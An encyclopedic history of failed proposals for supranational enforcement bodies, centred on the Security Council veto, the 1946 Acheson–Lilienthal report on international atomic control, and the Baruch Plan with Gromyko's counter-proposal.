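# Failed proposals for supranational enforcement authorities, from the Baruch Plan to world federalism

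## What an international enforcement authority would need

A supranational enforcement authority is an international body that can use sanctions or armed force to make states comply with an agreement or to punish them for breaking it. Its decisions bind even states that object to them. Governments, officials and private citizens repeatedly proposed such bodies during the twentieth century. French delegates asked for a League of Nations army in 1919. In 1946, the United States offered to transfer its atomic industry in stages to an international agency. In 1961, American and Soviet negotiators agreed in principle that national armies should be disbanded and that a United Nations force should then keep the peace. States never created any of these bodies with the powers proposed.

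Hooghe et al. (2017), in *International Authority*, trace the word "supranational" to the founding convention of the International Telegraphic Union in 1865, and its popularity to the years after the Second World War. Political scientists contrast supranational bodies with intergovernmental ones, in which national delegates decide under instructions from their governments, usually by unanimity, with help from a small secretariat. A supranational body can act against a member's wishes. States can give it that power by pooling, which means accepting joint decisions that no single member can block, or by delegation, which means handing a task to people who do not represent governments, such as judges or inspectors. Most enforcement plans needed delegation so that independent staff could find violations, and pooling so that the violator could not block the vote.

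A state under this kind of authority can remain sovereign. Hooghe et al. allow that it may keep the legal right to leave. That right is more awkward for an enforcement authority than for a trade organisation, because a member has the most reason to leave when it is about to be penalised. The Soviet Union still insisted on it. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, where delegates finished the UN Charter, Andrei Gromyko defended withdrawal as a sovereign right. Geib (1974) recounts in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* that Gromyko objected even to a sentence about departing members leaving the burden of peace to the others.

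### Alliances, collective security and peacekeeping

Under collective security, all members promise to resist any member that attacks another, whereas the members of an alliance promise to defend one another against outsiders. *Revitalising UN Collective Security* (Johnstone, 2024) draws this distinction and lists ways the UN falls short of the ideal. Members have no automatic duty to respond to aggression, since the Security Council must decide each case. The Council can never authorise action against its five permanent members, and states may still fight in self-defence without asking it.

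Collective security can rest on promises alone, without a supranational authority. Each government then decides in a crisis whether to send troops, and the UN has come to work much like this. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the Security Council recommended that members help, and an American-led coalition fought under the UN flag. In 1990 the Council authorised another American-led coalition, of more than 500,000 troops, to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The UN could not have raised or managed an army of that size. But when the Council relies on a coalition for force, it has little control over what the coalition does later. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited the resolutions of 1990 and 1991 as part of their legal case for invading Iraq, a reading that many other states and lawyers disputed.

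UN officials and member states invented peacekeeping, which the Charter does not provide for, largely because Cold War rivalry had blocked the methods that the Charter did provide. The principles in UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* are consent of the main parties, impartiality, and no force except in self-defence or defence of the mandate. The line between peacekeeping and enforcement has blurred since 1999, when the Security Council allowed peacekeepers in Sierra Leone to use force to protect civilians under imminent threat. But the host government still agrees to the mission, and the soldiers have no designated enemy to defeat. An enforcement authority has to be able to act against a government that has not agreed to its presence.

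### The parts of an authority

A working authority needs at least seven things.

- It needs something to control or inspect. Uranium mines, reactors, barracks and bomber factories have a location and a size, so an inspector can find and count them.
- It needs a rule for deciding that a state has broken the agreement. A unanimous council, a majority vote and a court are the usual candidates.
- It needs a force. This can consist of contingents, which are units that national armies lend and still own, or of volunteers whom the authority recruits itself.
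- It needs staff whom rival governments trust to report honestly and to obey the authority rather than their home countries.
- It needs a body that governs the staff and the force, and that can replace them.
- It needs an order of steps. A state that disarms before the authority works has no protection, while a state that opens its territory first may give away secrets and get nothing back.
- It needs the consent of states. Only governments can create it by treaty, and in many countries a parliament must approve.

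These parts depend on one another. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council came close to assembling all of them against a single country. It ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and to accept outside monitoring for years afterwards. It created a special commission of inspectors who reported directly to the Council, and it kept economic sanctions in place. The Council could do this because a coalition had just defeated Iraq in war and no permanent member stood in the way. The case does not show how to put a great power in the same position.

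One member of an authority's governing body can stop an investigation if it has a veto, as happened in Syria. In 2015 the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on those weapons, set up a joint team to identify who was using chlorine and other toxic chemicals there. In November 2017, Johnstone notes, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The work stopped even though the investigators still had the technical ability to find the culprits.

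### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the closest states have come to setting up an international enforcement authority. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, elects the rest for two-year terms. The Council began with eleven members and has had fifteen since 1965. Under the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. The Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions, such as cutting trade and communications, and if those are inadequate it can take military action. In Article 43, all UN members undertake to supply the troops through special agreements.

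These powers are supranational on paper, and for most states they are also supranational in practice. The five permanent members, however, can block their use under the voting rule in Article 27. Any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes (seven in the original Council), including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The article does not use the word "veto", but a negative vote from any of the five defeats the motion. By long practice, an abstention does not. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions or force, so a permanent member accused of aggression can veto action against itself.

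The Americans and British, like the Soviets, wanted the use of force to require great-power unanimity, though historians of the Cold War often connect the veto with Moscow. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, told leading senators that the United States had suggested the veto for its own benefit. Jan Smuts, the South African leader who advised Churchill, argued in a passage quoted by Geib that unanimity might block wise action but would also stop Russia from using the United Nations for ends that Washington and London opposed. Soviet diplomats did ask for the widest veto, but the quarrel was over discussion and peaceful settlement. At Dumbarton Oaks, the Washington estate where the great powers drafted plans for the organisation in 1944, they held that no great power should ever have to abstain. At San Francisco they tried to extend the veto to the discussion of a dispute, and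 gave way only when the Americans refused to accept such a charter.

The founders accepted the veto mainly for two practical reasons. The US Senate would not have ratified a charter without one, and the founders had concluded from the League of Nations, which the United States never joined, that an organisation without the great powers could not keep the peace. Johnstone argues that they built the Council to let the permanent members use force together when they chose to, and never meant it to restrain those members. Smaller states disliked this arrangement. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation responded by tearing up a copy of the Charter in front of them and inviting them to go home and explain what had happened to it.

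The veto is not the only obstacle to enforcement. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its veto ruled out any Security Council action, but the United States and its allies could lawfully have fought for Ukraine under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits collective self-defence. They chose not to because they were reluctant to fight a nuclear-armed state, and removing the veto would not have changed that.

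### The situation in 1945 and 1946

Only the United States had atomic bombs when the UN first met, and it had very few. Department of Energy (1993) figures put its stockpile at two weapons in 1945, nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. According to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013), the government did not release these numbers until 1993, so foreign diplomats had to guess at them. Meanwhile, the United States was rapidly demobilizing its conventional forces, and officials in Washington regarded the bomb as their counterweight to the Soviet troops in Europe.

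The Soviet Union was already working to end the American monopoly on the bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put Lavrentiy Beria in charge of "the development and production of an atomic bomb". The order covered uranium from Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia as well as Soviet deposits, and it gave Beria control of foreign intelligence about the bomb. Soviet work continued during the UN negotiations, as did American bomb production. Bernard Baruch presented the American control plan to the UN on 14 June 1946, and Gromyko replied on 19 June with a proposal to ban the bomb. On 21 June, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), a secret resolution, assigned two bombs to a new design bureau. One copied the plutonium weapon that the Americans had tested in New Mexico, and the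 other followed the uranium design dropped on Hiroshima.

The United States also had a voting advantage at the UN. Most members stood closer to Washington than to Moscow, which gave the Americans what the political scientist John Stoessinger called a "hidden veto". Soviet diplomats knew this. In Moscow in December 1945, they accepted the American proposal for a UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) with one change. The Americans wanted the commission to answer to the General Assembly, where majorities ruled. The Soviets insisted that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains, they could block anything they disliked. The General Assembly created the commission on those terms in January 1946.

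The American attitude to majority rule also depended a good deal on who was likely to win. In 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall told the General Assembly that the United States would give up the veto on peaceful settlement and on the admission of new members, but he did not extend the offer to the use of force. The United States cast no veto until 1970, because until then it won the votes that mattered. American vetoes became common once newly independent countries had changed the majority. By the end of October 2026 the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 164 vetoes and the United States 95.

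### Proposals from 1919 to 2009 and how they failed

The table sets out the main proposals, which vary widely in scale. Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, asked for 5,000 guards, and ten years later the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a force of up to 600,000.

| Years | Proposal | Intended powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | French plan for the League of Nations | An international force with a permanent general staff | Weaker form: a commission to advise on military questions |
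| 1932 | French plan at the Geneva disarmament conference | Bombers and other heavy weapons at the League's disposal | Never adopted |
| 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan | International control of dangerous atomic activities; in Baruch's version, punishment without a veto | Never adopted |
| 1946–1948 | Article 43 forces | National units on call for the Security Council | On paper only: no state ever signed a special agreement |
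| 1948 | Lie's UN Guard | 5,000 guards for truces and plebiscites | Weaker form: governments refused even 800 guards; a small UN Field Service followed in 1949 |
| 1948 | Chicago draft of a world constitution | A world government with its own courts and armed force | Never adopted |
| 1950–1954 | European Defence Community | One army merged from the forces of six countries | Never adopted: six governments signed, but the French parliament refused |
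| 1958 | Clark and Sohn's plan to rewrite the UN Charter | No national armies after 12 years; a UN force of 200,000 to 600,000 | Never adopted |
| 1960 | Soviet "troika" | Three officials, one from each political bloc, in place of the Secretary-General | Never adopted |
| 1961–1962 | American and Soviet plans for general and complete disarmament | A UN peace force after the abolition of national armies | Never adopted: agreed principles, but no treaty |
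| 1993 | Brian Urquhart's volunteer force | About 5,000 UN soldiers, at $380 million a year | Never adopted |
| 1996–2009 | Standby High-Readiness Brigade | National units ready to deploy quickly for the UN | Weaker form: a few peacekeeping tasks, then closure |

Most of these plans failed because states never adopted them, meaning that no treaty containing them came into force. This group includes the European army, although six states signed its treaty. These failures are evidence of what governments would refuse, but poor evidence of whether the proposed bodies would have worked, since none ever operated.

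Article 43 failed in another way. States ratified the obligation in 1945 as part of the Charter, where it remains, but the great powers could not agree on the forces it required. The Cold War, the usual explanation, accounts well for the failure in the 1940s but not for member states' failure to take up Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali's 1992 proposal to reopen the negotiations. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and the Council was agreeing more often than ever before.

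In the remaining cases, governments accepted a body but removed its power to coerce. The League received military advisers but no army. UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie got a field service, mainly for transport, communications and guard duty. The high-readiness brigade of the 1990s, a Danish initiative, could send troops abroad quickly, but it was made up of national contingents and kept the peace by consent. Proposals for something stronger continued. *Towards a Standing UN Force for Peacekeeping* mentions a "UN Intervention Force" proposed by a British defence institute in 2008 and a long series of plans for a UN Emergency Peace Service. To explain why no permanent UN force exists, Annie Herro points to objections of principle, practical difficulties, and the lack of an international campaign strong enough to create the political will. She adds that not every reason applies to every proposal.

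## International ownership of uranium and reactors in the Acheson–Lilienthal report

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, produced in Washington in March 1946, was the most thorough attempt to work out what an international authority should control. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, needed a position for the American delegate to the UNAEC, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb during the war, and James Conant, one of the project's scientific overseers. The committee handed the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired them. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone,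 Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recall in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they at first expected to list options without recommending any. After a month they agreed on a single plan, which they offered as "a place to begin". Its central idea, according to the summary in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would carry out every dangerous atomic activity in the world, and nations would do the rest under licence. Y-12's *United Nations Atomic Energy Commission stalls out*, a history from one of the wartime uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, credits Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling the mines.

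### Why the consultants rejected inspection

Early proposals for outlawing the bomb mostly left atomic plants in national hands and relied on inspectors to catch cheating. The consultants started with this approach too, but gave it up because of the physics. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a scarce form of uranium, or plutonium, which forms when common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. The plants that produce these materials for peaceful power can also produce them for bombs. An inspector in a national plant therefore has to find out what the owner intends to do with the product, and has to follow the material from the mine onwards, because no single checkpoint is reliable enough. For one diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235, the consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors, who would have to check employees as well as meters and keep track of where scientists, and probably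 students, were working.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report doubted that able people would work as inspectors. The job would consist largely of auditing and looking for bad faith, and an agency that did nothing else would fall behind the science. Its inspectors could not look for a device whose principle they had never heard of. Local people, Americans as much as anyone, would resent privileged foreigners asking questions in their factories, and sooner or later some official would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it.

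The consultants worried most about rivalry between countries. If every large country owns reactors, each knows that its neighbours could quickly build a bomb, and the fear that a neighbour will cheat gives it a reason to cheat first. The consultants thought no inspectorate could withstand that pressure, and they gave little weight to the possibility that good inspection might reduce the fear. Conant and Groves thought the draft played down inspection too much, and Lilienthal agreed to changes, but the final text still opposed relying on inspection alone.

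### The line between dangerous and safe

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small alterations. The problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon out of it. Much of what they classed as safe depended on "denaturing", which means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still work as reactor fuel but, they believed, not in a bomb.

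| Activity | Who would run it | Reason or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority alone | Nobody can make a bomb without uranium |
| Enriching uranium in the isotope 235 | The authority alone | It yields bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The authority alone | They yield bomb material, and also power for the host country |
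| Research on atomic explosives | The authority alone | The authority must be the first to learn of new dangers |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Nations or companies, under licence | Frequent visits, and fixed structures that leave no room for extra uranium |
| Small research reactors using denatured fuel | Nations or companies, under licence | Power too low to make much plutonium |
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and industry | Anyone | No restriction |

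The consultants decided against giving the authority a complete monopoly because they thought it would be hard to live under and would lose public support. They also wanted outside scientists to keep the authority's own staff from growing stale. They still calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would need about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, where the authority would make the safe reactor's fuel, so the authority would own about half of all atomic power.

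The consultants did not expect the division between safe and dangerous activities to be permanent. The international authority would do research on bombs so that it could tell when a new discovery had made a safe activity dangerous. The consultants asked how the authority could then take that activity back from nations that had built an industry on it, but left the question for later negotiators.

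### How ownership was meant to make cheating visible

Under the plan, the authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, and keep the stocks. Its geologists would continue to survey the world for new deposits. Any national uranium mine would break the agreement, whatever its purpose, and opening one would be what the consultants called a "red light". An inspector would only have to find the mine, without judging whether the ore was for power stations or bombs.

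This works well against the misuse of a known plant, but less well against a secret one, which the authority still has to find. The consultants accepted that a government could camouflage a single site or put it somewhere remote, but they thought the whole undertaking, from mine to weapon, was too large for any country to hide. They were also confident because they believed that rich uranium ore existed in relatively few places. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes uranium as a material that people in 1946 thought extremely scarce. It turned out to be fairly common. Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised the American delegation, already doubted in 1946 that one body could manage every source. Uranium is also a by-product of other mining, so the authority would have become involved in businesses unrelated to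 atomic energy.

The authority would own the denatured fuel used in licensed activities and lease it to operators, and the lease would give its staff the right to enter their facilities. The staff would visit mainly as engineers offering advice. The consultants expected them to see more in this role than police would, and expected the design work to attract scientists who would refuse jobs as inspectors. If the authority suspected a site where it had no lease, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court of Justice, which might then ask the government to admit the authority's staff. The consultants did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

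The Acheson–Lilienthal report says little about who would govern the proposed authority. Its staff would come from many countries. The report suggested that a United Nations organ, "perhaps the Security Council itself", would oversee the authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. This left open whether a permanent member could use its veto to protect itself from punishment, which Bernard Baruch tried to rule out three months later.

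### One state seizes the plants

The plan lists no penalties. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, the drafters left them out intentionally to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. They did, however, have an idea of what would restrain a government that wanted the authority's plants for itself.

The charter would spread reactors, separation plants and stockpiles among nations so that none gained an advantage by seizing those within its reach. The authority would make no serious attempt to defend these sites, because any UN guard, the consultants wrote, "could be little more than a token" against the host country's army. The authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it sensibly could, and denature them where possible.

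Suppose the authority has been at work for ten years and runs a plutonium reactor, a separation plant and a small stockpile in each of four countries. The government of one of them sends in troops. The authority knows within hours because its own engineers are in the control room. Other governments soon know too, and they need not argue about motives, since no state may lawfully run such a plant. They can also use the authority's accounts to estimate how much material the seizing state now holds, and in what form.

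A state that seizes the plants on its soil then has to make bombs. It can run the reactor to produce more plutonium, try to remove the denaturant from the stocks, and build weapons workshops. The consultants estimated that "a year or more" would pass before it had enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The other three host countries can use that time to take over the plants on their own soil and start making bombs. They can also attack with ordinary forces while nobody has an atomic weapon, or threaten to do so unless the troops leave. A government that foresees these responses has little reason to seize the plants.

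The year of warning refers to the time needed to produce bombs in militarily important numbers, and one or two might be ready much sooner. Nuclear Policy 101 says that loading separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into a finished device takes days or hours. A state that seized a stockpile of such material on its territory would save most of the year if it had secretly prepared its weapon workshops beforehand. Balancing the plants among countries would also have left differences in their industrial capacity. Two countries with identical reactors would produce bombs at different speeds if one had far more engineers and machine tools, and a country with no plants would have to depend on a neighbour that had them.

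Above all, although a seizure would break the charter, the charter would not oblige other states to respond, and Nuclear Policy 101 concludes that the plan relied heavily on their willingness to go to war. The consultants believed that no defence against atomic weapons existed, and they worried most about surprise attack. Yet their scheme relied on a country's ability to build bombs in reply to protect it, which is a slow form of deterrence. The economist Jacob Viner had argued in November 1945 that an attacker who could not destroy all of an opponent's bombs would have to expect retaliation. If Viner was right, governments could get some of the same protection by keeping their own bombs, without sharing uranium mines.

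### Denaturing

When the State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, Time magazine called denaturing its "heart & soul". Without denaturing, the consultants could not have left power reactors to nations and companies. They wrote that denatured material was useless for bombs by any known method unless the denaturant was removed, and that finding a way around this would take a very large scientific effort. They expected a government that diverted the fuel of one power reactor to need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

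Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the public would make too much of denaturing. Groves convened a group of them, and on 9 April the State Department (1946) released their statement. The twelve signers included Oppenheimer and Thomas, two of the five consultants. They explained that no chemical process can remove a denaturant, because isotopes of one element behave alike chemically. To remove it, a country would need a separation plant of the Oak Ridge type, though a smaller one, and would probably take one to three years to build it and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant would need only some months. The scientists thought it unwise to count on even one year unless there was good reason to believe that no such plant existed. They added that in some cases denatured material would still explode, with much less force.

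The statement meant that the rest of the plan had to ensure the authority could find secret sites. Denaturing gave a long warning only if the authority could be sure that no country had a hidden separation plant.

Denaturing failed more completely for plutonium. The denaturant is plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can start the chain reaction too early, so that the explosion is small. This is a serious problem in a design like the one used at Nagasaki. But weapon designers had thought of better designs before the first test in 1945, and Nuclear Policy 101 reports that American tests in the late 1940s proved they worked. Plutonium from an ordinary power reactor can produce an explosion of several kilotons or more.

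Low-enriched uranium, which fuels most of today's power reactors, is mostly uranium-238 and cannot explode in a bomb unless it is enriched further. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that denaturing is not technically possible, which is too sweeping for uranium. However, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium while the reactor is running. The consultants had said that a safe reactor would make no new bomb material as long as nobody put extra uranium or thorium into it, but low-enriched fuel already contains the uranium-238 that becomes plutonium.

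An authority set up in 1946 would therefore have learned within a few years that power reactors belonged in its dangerous category. It would then have had to take them from their owners, monitor them with the kind of inspectorate the consultants had rejected, or admit that it could give less warning than it had promised.

### Plants and knowledge in the Soviet Union

For the balance to work, the authority had to build plants in the Soviet Union like those at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, where the Americans made their plutonium. Soviet engineers would help run them, so a seizure would give Moscow trained staff as well as machinery. The consultants accepted that knowledge would spread under any plan of this kind, and proposed that the United States release its secrets in stages. They argued that the country would be giving up a monopoly it would lose anyway within five to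 twenty years.

In the letter it attached to the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee estimated that the first of these disclosures, the information UN delegates would need to discuss the plan at all, might save up to a year for a country able to build a bomb in five years. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could work that fast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the letter.

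The committee could not know how much Moscow had already learned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence the plans of the plutonium bomb, according to Y-12. American secrecy about the design therefore protected less than Washington supposed. The authority would have supplied working plants and practical experience, which mattered more because spies could not deliver them.

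The plan also gave the Soviet government grounds to object. The authority's geologists would need a right of access to any region whenever new knowledge called for another survey, and foreign managers would run mines and reactors in a country that admitted hardly any foreigners. A month after the Acheson–Lilienthal report was published, Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, reported from Moscow that there had been "absolutely no Soviet reaction". As far as the embassy knew, nobody had mentioned the report in public.

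### The IAEA and inspection of national plants

Governments eventually built a system close to the one the consultants had rejected. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that the consultants had warned this approach could never work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, owns no uranium mines and no power reactors. It inspects plants that belong to states or companies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these inspections. They may still enrich uranium, extract plutonium and hold stocks of both.

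Some of the Acheson–Lilienthal report's warnings have come true. Because national enrichment is lawful, governments argued for years about the purpose of Iranian plants that IAEA inspectors were visiting. In Iraq, inspectors checked the declared sites during the 1980s but missed a secret enrichment programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. International ownership would have made any national enrichment plant in Iran a violation from the start. It would have helped much less in Iraq, where the difficulty was finding the plants.

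The consultants were too pessimistic about inspection. The IAEA has recruited competent staff for decades, and most countries with reactors have not built bombs. But its task is easier than the Atomic Development Authority's would have been. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, so the IAEA has never had to assure one great power that another has none. Many of the countries it inspects also have a nuclear-armed ally, which weakens their motive to cheat. Its record therefore does not show whether inspection could have worked between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946.

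North Korea shows that a long warning is of little use when nobody is prepared to act on it. In December 2002 it expelled the IAEA inspectors who had been watching its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and the following month it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years, several times what the consultants had asked for, and spent them on talks that failed. Under the rules proposed in 1946, the warning would have come more than twenty years earlier, when North Korea began to build the reactor, but its neighbours would still have had to decide whether to go to war over it.

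## Punishment without a veto in the Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, turned the Acheson–Lilienthal report into official American policy in the spring of 1946. Truman had appointed him American representative to the UNAEC in March, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a plan others had written. He chose friends and associates as his advisers. Zaidi and Dafoe note that these advisers knew little about atomic matters and that Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch.

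Baruch objected that the report offered only a warning. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson replied that nobody could have absolute security. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that their groups unanimously opposed penalties when they met Baruch's team, apparently because they thought penalties unworkable in the politics of the time. Baruch also consulted the military chiefs. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz of the air forces supported penalties.

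Baruch had hoped to propose abolishing all weapons. Byrnes told him that this would be a serious mistake, and a senator advised him to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch, having lost that argument, tried to make the atomic agreement as secure as he could. Truman approved fixed penalties that were not subject to a veto before Baruch addressed the UNAEC on 14 June.

### Ownership, penalties and the veto

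Baruch asked for less international ownership than the consultants had. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. The authority would run the plants that made bomb material and own what they produced. It would also bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", but the form of control would vary with the deposit. Baruch wanted little interference with existing private and state businesses. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as handing mining and refining to private industry, although the speech does not settle the question.

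Letting companies or governments run some mines under licence would have weakened the consultants' rule that any national uranium mine broke the agreement, because an inspector would again have had to check where the ore went. Only the authority could lawfully operate separation plants and reactors that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, so a national plant of either kind would still have been a clear violation.

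He proposed that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that the authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one

Baruch called these offences international crimes. He suggested that the UN could also punish the individuals responsible, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, which were then under way. He left the penalties to the negotiators, asking only that they be as "immediate and certain" as possible.

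The UN Charter let any permanent member of the Security Council veto a penalty, so Baruch wanted the permanent members to give up the veto, but only on atomic energy. His listeners received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Removing the veto over punishment also reversed American policy. A year earlier, officials had insisted on the veto because they would not let an international body send American troops into action without American consent. Under Baruch's rule, a majority could, in principle, order penalties that Washington opposed. The risk was small in 1946, when most members of the Security Council sided with the United States.

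### The steps against a violator

If a government had sent soldiers to seize the authority's plants on its soil, other countries would have learned of the seizure under the consultants' plan and then decided for themselves what to do. Baruch wanted a legal procedure between the discovery and the response, and his delegation set out part of it in a memorandum to the UNAEC.

The authority would first report the seizure to the Security Council. The memorandum classed nearly every serious breach of the controls as a threat to the peace, so the Council would not have to argue over its right to act. The authority would settle lesser breaches itself, and the Council could enforce those decisions as procedural matters, to which the veto does not apply.

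The Council would then vote on the response. Baruch did not specify a majority, but if the Council's usual rule applied without the veto, seven of its eleven votes would have been enough, and the violator could not have blocked action alone. The Americans argued that this preserved the principle of great-power unanimity, since states would accept the arrangement freely. On that reading, the permanent members would keep their veto under the Charter and promise in a separate treaty not to use it. A government that had just broken the treaty by seizing a plant could break this promise too, and the other members would then have to decide whether to count its vote.

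After a vote to punish a violator, the Council would have had no troops to carry out the penalty, since the Article 43 forces did not exist. It could have ordered economic sanctions, but these would have worked slowly against a country that expected to have bombs within a year. Otherwise the members would have had to send their own armies. One drafter of the Acheson–Lilienthal report had already imagined such a war against an invented country, Ruritania, whose ruler expels the authority's staff to make a bomb. The other members declare war and fight with conventional weapons, bombing the atomic plant first. Baruch's rules would have given such a war a legal basis, but the members would still have had to fight it with their own armies.

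Zaidi and Dafoe interpret Baruch's "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" as including atomic attack. Only the United States could have carried out such an attack, and only until it gave up its bombs, so the most frightening penalty would have disappeared once the control system was complete.

Baruch thought speed essential. He estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret, although he presumed that no country would start a war with a single bomb. Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and his delegation's memorandum suggested that the treaty might define an armed attack to include some of the preparations for an atomic one. Other states could then have responded to those preparations with force, without waiting for the Council to vote.

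### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Gromyko's reply of 19 June left punishment to the states. Under his draft convention, countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, says each country would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations. Breaking the convention would count as a crime against humanity. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and make sure states kept the agreement, and the veto would apply to all of it.

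National penalties can deter a scientist or a company, but the likely violator of a ban on atomic weapons is a government, which would have to prosecute itself. The American and Dutch delegates asked in July how the ban would be made effective. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that Gromyko saw no serious obstacles if countries sincerely wanted control, and cited the conventions against weapons such as poison gas. This was a poor precedent, because Italy had accepted the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, but used gas in Ethiopia ten years later.

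Gromyko had better grounds for defending the veto. He said in July that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members on any question of peace and security. The Soviet Union had joined the United Nations on the condition of unanimity, and it could expect to lose most votes. According to a record in the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates later described the control agency as an "international trust" that the United States would dominate through its majority. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations, for the view that Moscow saw Baruch's clause as an attack on the whole basis of the postwar settlement.

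Some American officials saw the danger early. In a State Department *Memorandum* to Acheson in late June, James Doyle (1946) thought it unwise to take up enforcement before the UNAEC had worked out what an authority would do. By then Baruch had said publicly that punishment lay "at the very heart" of the matter.

### Whether the veto mattered

Within a week of Baruch's speech, the columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the clause that removed the veto over punishment. Critics argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse too. Other governments would then have to choose between fighting and giving way, and a veto would make little difference to their choice. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with the critics and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

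Acheson made the case in most detail on 2 November 1946, in a three-hour talk with John Ross, who recorded it in a *Memorandum of Conversation*. Acheson said that people wanted an automatic penalty, but none existed because no sheriff could arrest a state. Americans had the Soviet Union in mind as the violator. If it broke a treaty, he said, the world would split almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength and go to war. The forces envisaged in the Charter would be useless against a major power. Acheson called the talk of enforcement "paper talk" and complained that Baruch had led the United States into an insoluble problem. He still thought that the United States should set up an enforcement system, as long as nobody relied on it too heavily.

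Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued in a letter to Truman of 23 July that the other signatories would be free to do whatever they thought necessary against a violator, including going to war. The letter became public in September. A press report in the National Library of New Zealand quotes his advice to drop the veto question because it was "irrelevant" and the Americans should never have raised it.

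Baruch responded on 2 October by calling Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", according to an editorial note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace retorted that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" position had caused the deadlock. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* quotes Baruch as saying that Wallace had admitted his errors in private and then refused to sign a correction. According to the editorial note, Wallace denied that he had misread anything.

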